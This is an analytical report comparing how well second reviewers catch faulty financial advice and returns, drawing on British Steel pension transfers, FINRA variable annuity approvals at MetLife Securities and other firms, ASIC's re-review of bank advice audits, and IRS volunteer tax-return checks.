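About 8,000 members transferred out of the British Steel scheme. In November 2022 the FCA confirmed the rules of a compensation scheme for those who had lost money through unsuitable advice. Professional Pensions' *Final rules and dates on British Steel redress confirmed by the FCA* reported an FCA director's statement at the time that almost half the advice to members had been unsuitable. According to *Live Updates*, a digest of regulatory news, a joint update from the FCA and two other bodies in July 2024 put the share at 49% of the advice assessed. The 49% figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the director's statement.

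Compensation does not measure how often advice was unsuitable, because a client can receive unsuitable advice and lose nothing, for instance if investments did well or the client ignored the advice. By April 2023, Lighthouse's new owner, Quilter, had paid about £23.2 million to clients who had suffered a loss. Mansion Park had gone into liquidation, so its clients relied on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays when a failed firm cannot. By March 2023 the scheme had upheld 64 claims and paid just under £3 million. Without its limit of £85,000 for each client, the total would have been £5.3 million. A second reviewer who caught only some of these cases could have saved far more than the checks cost.

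In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who examines complaints against the financial regulators, reported on complaints about the FCA from 189 former British Steel members. The Commissioner found that the FCA's response to the unsuitable advice had not been sufficiently robust, proactive or timely, but could not establish that the FCA had unreasonably rejected a fairer and sufficiently developed alternative to its compensation scheme.

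The FCA now requires specialists to hold the qualification for giving investment advice as well, so that they can judge where the money is going. It planned to introduce this requirement in October 2020 but postponed it by a year when the pandemic disrupted exams, according to its web page *Improving the quality of pension transfer advice*. Since October 2020, a firm recommending a transfer has also had to obtain evidence that the client understands the risks. If a suitable workplace scheme would accept the money, the firm has to include it in the comparison. These changes give a second reviewer more evidence to check.

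The FCA's last update to this part of its handbook, on 26 June 2026, added guidance on how firms should present the risk that an employer or scheme fails. It did not change the rule that advice must be "given or checked" by a specialist, so a specialist who gives the advice still needs no second reviewer.

Daniel Thomas, an adviser who ran a small firm, avoided the requirement altogether, in the FCA's view. The FCA (2026) found that his firm's agreement did not allow him to advise on defined benefit pensions. He still advised 53 clients on transfers and misled pension providers about his qualifications, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *FCA fines unqualified financial adviser £743,000 over ‘reckless’ pension transfer advice*. Thomas has taken the case to the Upper Tribunal, so these findings are provisional.

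## Variable annuity sales in the United States: approval by a supervising principal

In the United States, a supervisor must approve almost every recommended purchase or exchange of a deferred variable annuity, however experienced the seller, whereas a British pension transfer specialist can give advice without a second reader. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an independent body that regulates American securities firms, set this rule. According to FINRA's *Variable Annuities*, these products are a leading source of the investor complaints it receives. A 2016 FINRA settlement gives one firm's approval rate and an estimate, from a random sample, of how many approved applications were faulty. Together, these figures set an upper limit on how many faulty applications the firm's reviewers could have caught.

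### How an exchange can leave the customer worse off

A variable annuity is a contract with an insurance company. The customer pays money, chooses among funds of shares, bonds and cash, and later receives an income that depends on how those funds perform. In a deferred annuity, the income starts some years after the customer pays. Many contracts offer optional guarantees, called riders, for an extra annual fee. A death benefit rider promises a minimum sum to the customer's survivors, and a living benefit rider usually promises a minimum income for life.

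Customers who take out much of their money in the early years usually pay a surrender charge, which can be 6% or more, according to FINRA's *Should You Exchange Your Variable Annuity?* (2016). Tax law lets customers exchange one variable annuity for another without paying tax on their gains, and sellers often promote this. An exchange can be sensible if the new contract is cheaper, has better funds or includes a guarantee the customer needs. But it can trigger a surrender charge, start a new surrender period, raise the annual fees and cancel a guarantee that has become valuable.

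Some contracts add a bonus to the money paid in, typically 3% to 5%. Suppose a customer gives up an annuity worth $100,000, pays a 3% surrender charge and receives a 4% bonus on the remaining $97,000. The new contract starts at $100,880, which is $880 more than the old one was worth. If the new contract costs an extra 0.5% a year, the higher fees use up that gain in less than two years, while the surrender period on a bonus contract lasts eight to ten years. A 7% commission on the exchange would be $6,790.

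### What Rule 2330 requires

The rule's text, in FINRA's *2330. Members' Responsibilities Regarding Deferred Variable Annuities*, gives the review to a registered principal, a supervisor registered with FINRA in one of three categories. The seller must first try to find out the customer's age, income, savings, tax status, tolerance for risk, need for ready cash and intended use of the annuity, among other things. The seller then signs a record of why the recommendation is suitable. For an exchange, that judgement has to take account of:

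- whether the customer would pay a surrender charge, start a new surrender period, lose existing benefits or pay higher fees;
- whether the customer would benefit from the new contract's improvements;
- whether the customer has exchanged another deferred variable annuity in the past 36 months.

The principal considers the same factors and may approve the transaction only after finding "a reasonable basis to believe" that it would be suitable. A principal who lacks the facts to decide therefore can't approve it. The principal signs a record of each approval or rejection.

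A supervising principal must decide whether to approve the sale within seven business days after the supervising office receives a complete and correct application, and before the firm sends the application to the insurer for processing. Some firms may forward the customer's money earlier, but only if the insurer agrees not to issue the contract until a principal has approved it. The review therefore takes place before the contract is issued but after the customer has agreed to the recommendation.

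The principal knows what the seller recommended, and the rule does not require the principal to contact the customer. A customer who forgets an earlier exchange at another firm may mislead both the seller and the principal, because the rule only requires the seller to ask about earlier exchanges and record the answer. But most facts about an exchange are easier to verify than a client's attitude to risk. Surrender charges, fees and guarantees are terms of the old contract, so the principal can check the application against that contract's documents.

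The rule also requires firms to train their principals and to watch for sellers who exchange annuities unusually often.

### MetLife Securities: 99.79% approved

In May 2016 FINRA fined MetLife Securities $20 million and ordered it to pay customers $5 million over applications to replace one variable annuity with another. The firm had approved 35,500 of these applications between 2009 and 2014. From a random sample, FINRA estimated that 72% of them misstated or left out at least one material fact about the costs or guarantees of the customer's existing contract. Some described the existing annuity to the customer as more expensive than the new one when it was cheaper. Others did not mention that the customer would lose a death benefit or a guaranteed income. The firm's principals had approved 99.79% of the applications they received. MetLife Securities neither admitted nor denied the findings.

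If 35,500 approvals were 99.79% of the total, the principals received about 35,575 applications and rejected about 75. Of the approved applications, 72%, or about 25,560, were faulty. If every rejection was justified, the principals received about 25,635 faulty applications and finally rejected 0.3% of them. Any unjustified rejection would make that share smaller.

The 72% is an estimate, and FINRA did not give the sample size in its announcement, but this uncertainty hardly affects the result. If only 60% of the approved applications were faulty, the principals would still have rejected at most 0.35% of the faulty ones.

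Corrections matter more because they could raise the catch rate well above 0.3%. FINRA wrote that the principals "ultimately approved" 99.79% of applications, so they may have sent some back and approved them after the seller fixed them. But only about 9,940 of the approved applications were free of material faults. Even if all 9,940 had arrived faulty and the principals had insisted on every correction, they would have caught 10,015 of 35,575 faulty applications, or 28%. (With the 60% estimate, the maximum would be 40%.) The true rate could be higher only if sellers withdrew many faulty applications after a principal questioned them and the firm left those out of its count.

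The 72% does not measure how many customers received bad advice, because some may have gained from the exchange despite a wrong figure on the form. But a principal can't judge whether an exchange is worthwhile from a form that misstates its cost.

The rule's current section on principals took effect on 8 February 2010, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-05*, so it probably did not cover the applications from 2009.

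FINRA gave several reasons for the failure. The firm did not ensure that its sellers obtained accurate information about the old contracts, and did not train them adequately to compare the two annuities. Its principals did not consider the relative costs and guarantees. The firm also gave neither sellers nor principals reasonable guidance or training on its best-selling rider, a guaranteed minimum income that cost 1% to 1.5% a year of a notional sum set by the contract. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the settlement, the firm also had no reasonable controls for checking whether its brokers had made the comparisons correctly.

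These causes suggest that asking the principals to read more carefully would have achieved little. The form misdescribed the old annuity, so a careful reader who never looked at the old contract would often have found the application persuasive.

### When a high approval rate is a warning sign

The approval rate limits the share of faulty applications that reviewers can have stopped by rejection, although the catch rate cannot be calculated from it. The limit is the rejection rate divided by the share of applications that were faulty when they arrived. The table gives this limit for a firm that, like MetLife Securities, rejects 0.21% of applications.

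| Share of submitted applications that are faulty | Most that rejections can have stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.21% | 100% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 5% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 72% | 0.3% |

An approval rate of 99.79% is worrying where products are complicated, sellers earn commission and nobody has measured the error rate. The cheapest next step is to compare a random sample of approved applications with the original contracts. If even 5% of them are faulty, the principals' rejections stopped at most a small share of the errors.

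A firm should also record which applications its principals return and what the seller changes, since an approval rate does not show any errors that principals catch this way. Setting a target for rejections would be a poor remedy, because a principal could meet it by refusing sound applications.

### Settlements in 2026

Several firms settled cases about annuity reviews with FINRA in 2026 without admitting or denying its findings. At World Investments, a New Jersey firm, FINRA (2026) found that principals had approved more than 50 exchanges without information that the rule requires them to consider. The firm's standard form omitted some of the necessary facts, such as the surrender charge, the benefits the customer would lose and any exchange in the past 36 months. The firm's written procedures nominally required principals to consider these facts, but the principals "routinely failed to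 seek or consider this critical information", according to the order as quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

World Investments also sold annuities whose returns depend on a market index. The firm had collected information about customers' finances, goals and tolerance for risk, but supervisors approved most of these recommendations without considering it, so a better form alone would not have prevented the problem.

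At Infinity Financial Services in California, a seller misstated the costs, fees and share classes of proposed annuities. The firm approved ten exchanges and two purchases without noticing, and the customers paid $25,436 in extra costs.

Customers of Ameriprise, a much larger firm, were exchanging their annuities for new ones with a guaranteed lifetime income. That income grew by regular credits until the customer began to draw it, so the credits were worth most to those who waited. But 114 customers could already draw an income from their old annuity and either planned to start doing so soon after the exchange or did. FINRA (2026) found that the firm had given its principals too little guidance on whether such customers would gain enough from the credits to justify the higher fees. A principal could therefore have had every relevant fact and still not known how to weigh them. The exchanges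 cost these customers an average of $8,719 each.

Centaurus Financial, a California firm with about 570 sellers, required two principals to approve each variable annuity transaction, one at the seller's branch and one at the central office. Even so, one seller, Patrick Carroll, made 88 unsuitable exchanges between February 2016 and October 2019, according to FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2026).

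Carroll moved customers out of annuities that were still in their surrender period and into bonus annuities, which generally had higher fees and longer surrender periods. The customers paid $561,409 in surrender charges, or about $6,400 per exchange, and 25 of them also gave up existing benefits. Carroll recorded both the charges and the bonuses, so the charges were not hidden. At times his paperwork assured customers that the bonus would "offset" what they paid, which is the reasoning in the example of the $100,000 annuity.

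Both principals worked from the application and its paperwork. The firm had not given its reviewers reasonable guidance on how surrender charges affect suitability, or reasonably detailed standards for judging the loss of benefits. Because the two principals relied on the same papers and lacked the same guidance, their reviews were far from independent, and the second approval probably added little protection.

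Carroll gave similar reasons for dozens of exchanges. A principal who sees one application alone might find it reasonable, and the repetition becomes obvious only when someone compares the applications. To catch such patterns, the rule requires firms to monitor each seller's rate of exchanges. Centaurus produced a quarterly report but gave little guidance on how to review it. In December 2019 the firm restricted Carroll's annuity recommendations, and the unsuitable exchanges stopped.

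Other firms did not monitor the rates at all. World Investments relied mainly on its principals' approval of individual transactions and missed at least two sellers with exceptionally high rates. At Cambridge Investment Research in Iowa, nobody detected one seller's 22 inappropriate exchanges, which cost 14 customers $129,939 in unnecessary surrender charges.

FINRA's summaries of these cases give no approval rates and, like the FCA's final notices, cover only firms where the regulator found fault.

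### Sales revenue and the reviewer

MetLife Securities earned at least $152 million in commission from replacements over the six years, or about $4,300 for each approved application. Rejecting an application therefore cost the firm several thousand dollars, unless the customer bought something else. Bad approvals cost it nothing at the time, and the fine and compensation it eventually paid came to about a sixth of the commission.

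This presumably puts pressure on a principal who works for the firm, but FINRA did not find that revenue had influenced the principals at MetLife Securities. It called the misstatements negligent and pointed to poor training and missing comparisons. It didn't say in its announcement how the firm paid its principals.

According to FINRA, every misstatement and omission made the new annuity look better. Careless errors should sometimes make it look worse, so the pattern suggests that the people filling in the forms were influenced by wanting to sell, unless FINRA counted only errors that favoured a sale. The pattern is weaker evidence about the principals, because a reviewer who doesn't check the forms against anything will approve errors in either direction. A fairer test of the principals' incentives would give the same applications to some whose pay depends on sales and some whose pay does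 not.

The conflict of interest that FINRA found at Centaurus concerned two sellers. Certain annuities came in two versions with virtually identical benefits. Insurers generally paid the firm a 7% commission on one version and none on the other, which cost customers 0.85 to 0.9 percentage points less a year. The two sellers recommended the version that paid a commission, and after the first year they also charged customers up to 1% a year to manage the funds inside it. Centaurus prohibited most of its sellers from combining the commission with a management fee but allowed these two to do so. FINRA found that the firm had no procedures reasonably designed to limit the conflict. A principal who rejected such a sale because of the double charge would have been refusing something the firm had expressly allowed.

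## Advice audits at Australian banks, re-reviewed by the regulator

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advice in Australia, reviewed 160 client files that auditors at ten large advice firms had already examined. *Financial advice* (2017), also known as Report 515, compares ASIC's findings on each file with the auditors' findings. The British and American regulators read advice that had passed a review, but they rarely had the reviewer's findings on each file to compare with their own.

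The auditors reviewed files after the advice had been given, so they could not stop it. They could only recommend that the firm retrain the adviser, watch them more closely, or correct the advice and compensate the client.

The auditors also saw very little of the advice. A routine audit typically covered two to eight of an adviser's files and took place every three months to two years, depending on the firm and the adviser's record. If an adviser advises 100 clients in a year and makes an error with 20 of them, an auditor who reads five files at random will see one of the 20 on average, and so miss 95% of the errors even if they judge every file correctly.

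Audits helped to identify bad advisers. When ASIC ordered five financial institutions to name advisers they suspected of serious misconduct or gross incompetence, the institutions listed 149. Audits had been central to identifying 58 of them. Customer complaints, the next most productive source, had been central to identifying 34. These figures leave out any bad advisers whom nobody had identified.

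### How ASIC chose and re-read the files

ASIC picked two advice firms from each of the five institutions (AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac), one that mostly employed its advisers and one that mostly used self-employed advisers. At each firm it selected four advisers: one who had raised concerns at a previous institution, the one with the most clients, and two chosen at random from those with no known history of problems. It then took four files per adviser, two from the latest routine audit and two from a new audit that it ordered the firm to do on the adviser's five most recent pieces of advice.

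An outside consultant reviewed 90 of the files and ASIC's analysts reviewed 70, with a colleague checking each review for consistency. They looked for evidence in the file that the adviser had met three legal duties: to act in the client's best interests, to give appropriate advice, and to put the client's interests ahead of the adviser's own. ASIC then compared their verdicts with the auditors'.

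ASIC had also collected the auditors' results and working papers. It does not say whether its reviewers saw these before reaching their own verdicts, so the second review may not have been blind.

The sample was also not random, because ASIC deliberately included files that the auditors had rated highly and files they had rated poorly. This can make auditors look better than they are. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 files, 500 of which are non-compliant, and correctly fail 100 of the 500, or 20%. If a regulator then draws 80 of the files they failed and 80 of the 900 they passed, it will find about 36 non-compliant files in the second group. The auditors will appear to have caught 80 of 116 non-compliant files, or 69%. Weighting the two groups by size would correct this, but ASIC did not publish the numbers needed.

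### What the auditors had found

ASIC judged that 131 of the 160 files, or 82%, failed at least one of the three duties.

| ASIC's verdict | Auditor recorded a failing | Auditor only commented | Auditor found nothing wrong | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed all three duties | 14 | 49 | 29 | 92 |
| Failed one or two duties | 5 | 23 | 11 | 39 |
| Met all three duties | 0 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 19 | 72 | 69 | 160 |

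ASIC rated an audit effective if the auditor found every failing, partially effective if the auditor found some, and ineffective if the auditor found none. It rated 18% of the audits effective, 57% partially effective and 25% ineffective. All 29 effective audits were of files in which neither ASIC nor the auditor found anything wrong. In the 131 files that ASIC failed, no auditor found every failing.

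The 25% figure understates how often auditors missed every problem, because it includes 29 files with no problems to find. Auditors found nothing wrong in 40 of the 131 files that ASIC failed, or 31%. They did no better on the worst files, finding nothing wrong in 32% of those that failed all three duties, compared with 28% of those that failed one or two.

The 57% figure also overstates how well the auditors did. In 72 of those 91 files, the auditor commented on a compliance issue but did not record it as a breach. Auditors recorded a breach in only 19 files, or 15% of those that ASIC failed.

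They recommended corrective action more often than they recorded breaches. ASIC thought some action was due in 127 of the 131 cases, and the auditors recorded that it was required in 80. ASIC counted 48 cases in which action was due and the auditor recommended none, so auditors recommended action in 79 of the 127 cases that needed it, or 62%. (The eightieth was presumably a case in which ASIC saw no need for any.)

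The auditors found 15%, 62% or 69% of the bad files, depending on what counts as finding an error. The 62% figure is closest to a catch rate because it covers cases in which the auditor tried to get something put right. It is still generous, because ASIC thought the recommended action was often inadequate, and a recommendation to retrain the adviser does not help the client whose file revealed the problem.

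The figures don't show how many clients lost money. ASIC drew no conclusions about harm, and said none of the failings in these files raised a serious compliance concern about the adviser.

### Questions that a bad file can pass

ASIC found that the auditors' questionnaires often did not match the law. Most had no direct question about whether the advice was appropriate for the client. Some covered whether the adviser had disclosed conflicts of interest but did not properly test whether the adviser had put the client first.

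Suppose a client has $200,000 of retirement savings in a fund that charges 0.7% a year. The adviser works for a bank that owns a similar fund charging 1.2%, and recommends switching to it. The written advice discloses that the bank owns the new fund and will earn fees from it. The audit questionnaire includes the question "Did the adviser disclose any conflict of interest?", and the auditor correctly answers yes. But the advice still fails the duty that the question was meant to test, because the client will pay an extra $1,000 a year and nothing in the file shows what they will get for it.

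A weak audit question could have let through one of ASIC's real cases in the same way. The written advice mentioned the client's existing retirement fund, so an auditor who was asked whether the adviser had "considered" it might have answered yes. But the actual auditor noticed that the adviser had not compared the two funds' insurance premiums or worked out which benefits the client would lose.

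Different auditors can answer yes-or-no questions quickly and consistently. These questions work well when the fact being checked is what matters, such as whether a client signed a form. But whether an adviser met the duty to put the client first depends on the reasons for the recommendation, and a disclosure paragraph is only weak evidence of those reasons.

ASIC's *Appendix 3 to Report 515* (2017) suggests better questions. Each is followed by "Why/Why not?", which the auditor answers before recording whether the file passes. On conflicts, ASIC recommends asking whether the advice earns extra revenue for the adviser or a related business, what additional benefits the client receives, and whether a reasonable adviser with no conflict would have given the same advice. An auditor can't answer these questions by finding a paragraph in the file, but they take longer, and two competent auditors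 are more likely to answer them differently.

### Amended files and missing copies

When auditors found gaps in a file, they sometimes told the adviser to fill them. In one case, the adviser had not properly recorded meetings with the client. The auditor recommended writing notes, under the current date, of what the adviser remembered about the client's circumstances and their reasons for choosing particular insurance. Advisers often changed the file without contacting the client, sometimes up to 12 months after giving the advice.

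ASIC accepted that an adviser should reconstruct missing notes, provided the notes were dated when they were reconstructed. But it expected the auditor to record the original failing and lower the adviser's rating. It also wanted the adviser to check the notes with the client, and to prefer the client's memory if it differed from the notes. Otherwise an audit can fill the gaps in a file without anyone finding out whether the advice suited the client.

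Eight of the ten firms did not routinely keep a copy of the file as it stood when the auditor read it. One explanation was that copies would cost too much and take too long. Without them, a later reviewer can't tell whether an auditor overlooked a missing document or whether somebody added or removed documents afterwards.

This also weakens ASIC's comparison, because its reviewers may not have read quite the same files as the auditors. If advisers had filled gaps in the files after the audits, ASIC would have found fewer failings than the auditors could have found. If papers had gone missing, the auditors would look worse than they were.

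### Whether the auditors were competent

ASIC thought a lack of competence might explain some of the missed failings, but not all. Among the files that ASIC considered non-compliant, auditors missed every failing in 37% of those from routine audits, but only 23% of those from audits that ASIC had ordered. They also recommended action in 67% of the cases that needed it in the ordered audits, compared with 58% in the routine ones. The same firms could evidently do better when they knew the regulator would read the results, which suggests that effort or resources were part of the problem.

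The evidence for this is modest. The two groups each had about 65 non-compliant files, and a gap as large as the one between 37% and 23% would arise by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100. The ordered audits also covered each adviser's latest advice, which may have been easier to assess. Even with the regulator watching, auditors found nothing wrong in nearly a quarter of the non-compliant files, so extra effort alone would not have solved the problem.

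Sean Graham, who runs a compliance business, blamed both a lack of competence and commercial pressure in Professional Planner's *ASIC’s Report 515 puts licensees’ auditors under scrutiny*. He quoted a compliance manager as saying, "we're compliance people, not lawyers. You can't expect us to know the law." He also argued that compliance staff often put their employer's commercial interests first to avoid friction, which might explain why they had files "fixed".

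Graham proposed that independent outsiders do the audits, and a business like his could profit from that change. ASIC did not compare in-house auditors with outside ones, so its results neither support nor contradict him. An outsider would have less reason to please the advisers, but that independence would not help if the firm supplied the same questionnaire.

### Missed failings or different standards?

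ASIC treated its own reviewers' verdicts as correct. If an auditor passed a file and ASIC failed it, ASIC counted that as the auditor's mistake, although the two may simply have judged the same advice differently.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 if they agree on every file and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The calculation starts from a table of both reviewers' verdicts. Here, an auditor's verdict on a file counts as a fail only if they recorded a breach.

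| | ASIC failed the file | ASIC passed the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor failed the file | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Auditor passed the file | 112 | 29 | 141 |
| Total | 131 | 29 | 160 |

They agreed on 19 + 29 = 48 files, or 30%. To find the agreement expected by chance, suppose that each side had handed out the same number of passes and fails at random. The auditors failed 11.9% of the files and ASIC failed 81.9%, so both would fail 0.119 × 0.819 = 9.7% of them. Both would pass 0.881 × 0.181 = 16.0%. Together that makes 25.7%. Kappa is the actual agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

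(0.300 − 0.257) / (1 − 0.257) = 0.06.

By this measure, the auditors and ASIC agreed barely more often than by chance. If an auditor's comment also counts as failing the file, the two agreed on 120 files (75%), compared with 54% expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.45. Whether comments count as failures affects the result more than the details of the statistic do.

Kappa treats the two reviewers as equals, so it can't show which of them was right or the direction of their disagreements. ASIC failed 131 files, including all 19 that the auditors failed and 112 that they passed. Given those totals, 0.06 is the highest kappa possible. The low figure therefore reflects how many files each side failed, and does not mean that the auditors picked files to fail at random.

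Two equally strict reviewers who sometimes made mistakes would disagree in both directions. The one-sided disagreements here suggest that ASIC was stricter, more thorough, or both. They could also have arisen if ASIC's reviewers read the auditors' findings first, because they would then have been unlikely to overlook anything an auditor had noticed.

ASIC's standard was strict. It required positive evidence in the file that the adviser had met each duty, so an adviser who gave good advice but kept poor notes would fail. The FCA's reviewers in Britain, by contrast, put files with serious gaps in a separate category. In 2018, ASIC reviewed 250 randomly selected files on setting up a self-managed superannuation fund, a private pension fund that its members run themselves. *SMSF advice needs significant improvement* reported that 91% of the files did not comply with the best interests duty and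 related obligations. The failings ranged from poor record-keeping to advice likely to do significant financial damage. A standard that so many files fail is more useful for showing what an industry has to improve than for identifying the clients who need help.

The 72 files on which an auditor only commented are the most likely to involve a difference of opinion, because the auditor had noticed something but may have thought it minor or been reluctant to call it a breach. The 40 files in which the auditor found nothing look more like oversights. ASIC noted that auditors commonly passed files with incomplete documents, and whether a document is missing is largely a question of fact.

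ASIC could have tested its consistency by having two of its reviewers assess some files separately. It had colleagues check each review, but did not report how often they disagreed. If two ASIC reviewers reached opposite verdicts on one file in ten, that would account for about 16 of the 160 files. To account for all 40 misses, they would have to disagree on a quarter of the files, with ASIC always the stricter side. Some of the misses were probably differences of judgement, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

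### Later reviews, up to 2026

ASIC later also examined reviews done before the client receives the advice, which Australian firms call pre-vetting. Its *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025) covered 100 files in which an adviser had recommended setting up a self-managed fund or moving money into one. Of these, 47 contained a record of pre-vetting.

| | Record of pre-vetting | No record of pre-vetting |
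|---|---|---|
| Files | 47 | 53 |
| Did not show compliance | 33 (70%) | 29 (55%) |
| Significant concern about harm to the client | 13 (28%) | 14 (26%) |

ASIC concluded that pre-vetting was often ineffective. In 33 files, a reviewer had let through advice that ASIC later failed, and 13 of those files raised significant concerns about harm. ASIC used warning signs to choose the files, so the 70% failure rate in this sample does not show how often pre-vetted advice in general still contains errors.

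The second column shows files with no recorded check, a comparison group that the British pension transfer reviews lacked. The pre-vetted files did worse, but not necessarily because of the pre-vetting. Nine of the 12 firms' policies called for pre-vetting the work of advisers who had recently joined, and new advisers may make more mistakes. The gap of 15 percentage points could also be due to chance, especially as the 47 files came from only 14 advisers. The catch rate remains unknown because, as in the British reviews, the sample leaves out any drafts that a reviewer stopped.

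Eight firms had policies that required pre-vetting of all advice, all advice on self-managed funds, or all such advice that involved borrowing to buy property. At three of the eight, ASIC saw no evidence that the required checks had taken place, so a pre-vetting policy is poor evidence that a firm checked its advice.

The content of the policies seemed to matter. Advisers generally complied more often at firms whose policies covered ASIC's published list of points to consider, such as whether the client has the time and skill to run a fund and whether a cheaper alternative would do. Better firms may simply write better policies, but ASIC recommended that reviewers check suitability in detail during pre-vetting.

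ASIC's *Safeguarding super* (2026) examined a different kind of second reader, the trustee that runs a client's retirement account. Many advisers take their fees directly from this account, and the trustee is supposed to check a sample of the advice documents. In 2024 ASIC found that three of ten trustees reported no risk-based or random checks of these documents. The 2026 review covered six trustees of accounts with a wide choice of investments. Over 17 months they reported just over 2,580 checks, about one for every 280 members with an adviser.

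The trustees reported problems in nearly 250 of these checks, or a little under 10%. One trustee made only 21 checks and found problems in 75% of them. It may have picked the most suspicious documents, applied a stricter standard or dealt with worse advisers, but we can't tell which from the percentage alone. ASIC expects trustees to confirm that the client received a genuine service related to their retirement savings and to look out for identical advice given to many clients, but not to judge whether the advice is good.

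ASIC told trustees to define what counts as a problem, set a minimum number of checks each month and follow up on what they find. It also told them to check regular random samples as well as suspicious cases.

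## Volunteer-prepared tax returns in the United States: file samples against anonymous visits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, oversees a programme in which volunteers prepare tax returns free of charge, mainly for people who are elderly, disabled, on low incomes or not fluent in English. In 2026 the volunteers filed over 2.8 million returns at more than 9,000 sites, according to the IRS (2026). A second volunteer must check each return before the taxpayer signs it.

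In 2013, IRS analysts reviewed a sample of volunteer-prepared returns and their supporting documents, and found 91% of the returns correct. That same year, staff from the IRS's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), posed as taxpayers with invented circumstances, and volunteers prepared only 51% of their returns correctly. The regulators in the pension and annuity cases could not make this comparison because they had no clients whose true circumstances they knew in advance.

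### Who reviews a return

The IRS's *VITA/TCE Volunteer Quality Site Requirements* (2025) set out the current rules for the programme's two branches, Volunteer Income Tax Assistance and Tax Counseling for the Elderly. Sites must have someone other than the preparer review every return. A site should have a designated reviewer who does nothing else, but if it can't spare one, preparers may review each other's returns. The reviewer must hold an IRS certificate at or above the return's level of difficulty. To earn a certificate, volunteers must score at least 80% on a test within two attempts.

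The taxpayer first fills out an intake form with questions about family, income, expenses and events during the year. The preparer must go through every question with the taxpayer, including any left blank, before starting the return. The reviewer then compares the finished return with the form, the taxpayer's documents and the preparer's notes. Under the rules, the reviewer must also involve the taxpayer, who should confirm the facts. If the reviewer finds an error, the site must correct it before the taxpayer signs.

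This check takes place before the return is filed, and it isn't blind. Its advantage over the checks on pension transfers and annuities is that the rules require the client to take part. A reviewer who asks "Did you pay anything into a retirement account?" can find a deduction that isn't in the papers.

The IRS defines a return as accurate if the volunteer applied the law correctly and the return has no errors based on the intake form, the interview, the documents and the notes. A return can meet that definition and still cost the taxpayer money, for example if it omits a deduction for a retirement account that the preparer never asked about and the taxpayer never mentioned.

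### The IRS's sample of returns

Each year IRS analysts visit a random sample of sites and pick three returns at each that the site's own reviewer has passed but the taxpayer hasn't yet signed. The results therefore estimate the error rate after review, but not how many errors the reviewer corrected.

In 2025 the IRS planned to read 330 returns at 110 sites. From 24 February it limited its analysts' travel to trips already under way and visits to nearby sites. The analysts read returns at only 45 sites. They reviewed another 61 by video or telephone, but saw no returns because these sites had no secure way to send taxpayers' documents. The other four sites never opened.

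According to the IRS's *Quality Statistical Sample Review Results for SPEC Partners and Employees* (2025), 127 of the 133 returns that analysts read were correct. After weighting the returns by how it had chosen them, the IRS estimated that 95.77% of returns were accurate, with a 90% confidence interval from 89.83% to 98.74%. The remaining error rate was therefore probably between 1.3% and 10.2%, or about 35,000 to 285,000 returns if that range applied to all 2.8 million filed that year.

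The IRS had planned for a margin of 5 percentage points, but the interval's lower limit is almost 6 points below the estimate. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, although travel cuts also affected which sites the analysts saw. Sites near an analyst's home may be better or worse than remote ones. The IRS also left out new sites and those that had prepared fewer than 50 returns the year before, where volunteers may have had less practice.

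### Returns with and without a proper interview

The analysts also record whether volunteers followed the required steps, but these records have not always been reliable. TIGTA's *Better Adherence to Procedures Is Needed* (2016) examined all 103 of the IRS's site reviews from 2015 and found that analysts had wrongly passed 26 sites. At 18 of these sites, the analyst had marked the interview process as failed but the quality review as passed. TIGTA pointed out that a working quality review would have caught the inadequate interviews.

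In the IRS's *FY 2017 Stakeholder Partnerships, Education and Communication (SPEC) Quality Statistical Sample (QSS)* (2017), 211 of 219 returns (96%) were correct when volunteers completed both the interview and the quality review, compared with 70 of 83 (84%) when they did not complete both. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the IRS concluded that following the process leads to more accurate returns.

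That may be true, but volunteers who skip steps may also be less experienced, busier or working on harder returns. And an analyst who has just found an error may look more critically at how the volunteers worked. To measure the effect of the process itself, the IRS would have to randomly assign similar returns to the full process or a shortened one.

These figures could also understate the value of the interview. Returns prepared without a proper interview are the most likely to have incomplete files, and the analyst judges them from those files. An 84% accuracy rate for these returns may only mean that 84% of them matched the facts in their files.

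### Auditors posing as taxpayers

Between February and April 2013, TIGTA's auditors anonymously visited 39 sites in ten states. Each presented one of three invented scenarios, which covered only topics on which the IRS had trained its volunteers. TIGTA had worked out the correct return for each scenario beforehand.

In the first scenario, a single taxpayer who lives with a sibling earned $17,034 during the year working as a teacher's aide, in a home improvement store and in another shop. The taxpayer's eight-year-old child or grandchild visits for about three months in the summer and lives elsewhere during the school year. The taxpayer received $7.35 in interest, spent $350 on school supplies and won $1,900 on slot machines, from which the casino withheld $285 in tax.

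The correct refund is $311. To calculate it, the volunteer has to find out where the child lives, because a child who stays for only three months does not entitle this taxpayer to the tax credits for parents. The winnings count as income, and the $285 counts as tax already paid. The volunteer also has to notice that a teacher's aide who works at least 900 hours in a school year can deduct up to $250 of the cost of supplies. An experienced preparer would find none of this difficult, but only 4 of the 13 returns volunteers prepared for this scenario were correct.

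Volunteers did better with a divorced parent who qualified for several credits (9 of 13 returns correct) and with an employee who was also self-employed (7 of 13). Altogether, 20 of the 39 returns were correct, or 51%, according to TIGTA's *Inconsistent Adherence to Quality Requirements Continues to Affect the Accuracy* (2013). The IRS ran similar visits that year, and 49% of its 43 returns were correct.

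TIGTA also scored each topic separately:

| Topic | Returns on which it arose | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 39 | 100% |
| Interest | 26 | 100% |
| Gambling winnings | 13 | 92% |
| Business expenses | 13 | 69% |
| Credit for retirement saving | 26 | 62% |
| Deduction for teachers' supplies | 13 | 54% |
| Deduction for paying into a retirement account | 13 | 46% |

Volunteers made no errors copying wages and interest, which employers and banks report on standard forms. They did much worse with deductions and credits that someone had to ask about or look for on the intake form.

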